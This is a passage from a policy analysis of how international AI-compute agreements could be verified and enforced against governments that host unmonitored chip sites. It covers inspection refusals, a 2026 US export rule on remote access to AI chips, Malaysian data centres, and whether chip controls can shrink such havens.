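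A government that has signed an agreement can still turn inspectors away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating refusal as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or making it a violation in itself. This would prevent a host from gaining time by arguing about evidence. But it would also punish governments that have other secrets to protect. A state might refuse entry to a military base because of the weapons there, and inspectors would have no way to distinguish that from a refusal meant to hide AI training.

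Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, even with a host's cooperation, states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires verification devices in the data centres and a separate facility that both sides trust. It is meant to work even if developers can scatter training across small sites with little loss, but it depends on cooperation because they find that satellites and espionage reveal only the broad outline of another state's computing, such as its investment in chips or power.

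A state that never joined the agreement would have no duty to admit anyone. Other countries could still gather information from satellites, spies and defectors, and try to keep chips out. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes export controls on AI chips and restrictions on renting computing to countries outside the agreement. Those measures would make it harder to build a new site there, but they would not close one that already had its chips.

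Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in keeping AI chips concentrated in a few countries, because fewer governments then have to take part. If nearly all the chips were in ten countries, the refusal of an eleventh might hardly matter. Selling chips widely increases the number of governments that have to take part.

### Who could put pressure on the host?

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, gives the fullest official list of ways to pressure a host government. Under the rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may restrict imports from them, require licences for more of their chips, lower their standing in the export-control system, or blacklist the companies involved.

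The rule already puts some pressure on host governments. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. Officials will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A government that protected a smuggler could therefore make it harder for legal data centres in its country to get chips.

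Malaysia's plan to make data centres report their chips and power use may be partly a response to American pressure. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister spoke about the plan just before the US rule came out. But Malaysia has its own reasons to monitor power use, so the pressure may not have been decisive.

The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, these could reach the strictest draft training limit in 39 days, so a host could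 follow the American rule and still have a site that the strictest agreement would forbid.

Chips already abroad fall under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that existing data centres above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A site that already has all the chips it needs could ignore that threat. If it started a 100-day run at the beginning of the 90 days, it would finish about ten days after the deadline.

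American officials have also been slow to act. They investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, for over two years before blacklisting it in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips and denies sending any to China. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies tried to reserve computing abroad before the new rule arrived.

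The American government does not always want to restrict supply either. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, about 100 times as many as $300 million would buy at the price of Lui's order. The controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China, not to limit AI everywhere. They show that the American government can press a host government when it wants to, but not that it would do so for the sake of an international agreement.

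Pressure would work best on a country such as Malaysia, which wants more data centres and trades heavily with the countries that supply them. It would work less well on Iran, which is already under heavy sanctions and has less to lose. If the host were the United States or China, no outside government could apply much pressure, and each would have to rely on the other's wish to preserve the agreement. China would also have to control sales of chips made by its own companies, because American export rules would do little to stop them.

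### Can chip control make havens unimportant?

The case for chip control is that it would stop a haven from growing. Once every new chip goes to a monitored building, a protecting government can offer land, electricity and secrecy but cannot replace a broken H100. The haven's stock would shrink each year as chips failed, while raids, informers and sales records elsewhere reduced the number of untraced chips.

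However, the limits are fixed amounts of computing, so old chips can still exceed them, only more slowly. Tracking future sales won't find chips already transferred without a record. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for dangerous abilities. A haven's chips could therefore become more dangerous even as their number fell.

Which effect is stronger depends mainly on the limit. At 10²⁷ FLOP, a haven would need hundreds of thousands of chips, and chip controls could probably keep it from getting them. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need only a few hundred, and no registry is likely to be complete enough to rule that out. But a site that small would hardly need protection, because the local authorities would probably never notice it. Official protection would help most with sites of a few thousand to tens of thousands of chips, which a smuggling network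 could supply but the power company would notice. Outside governments would have to close those sites within weeks of finding them, but in the chip cases of 2025 and 2026 they usually took years.
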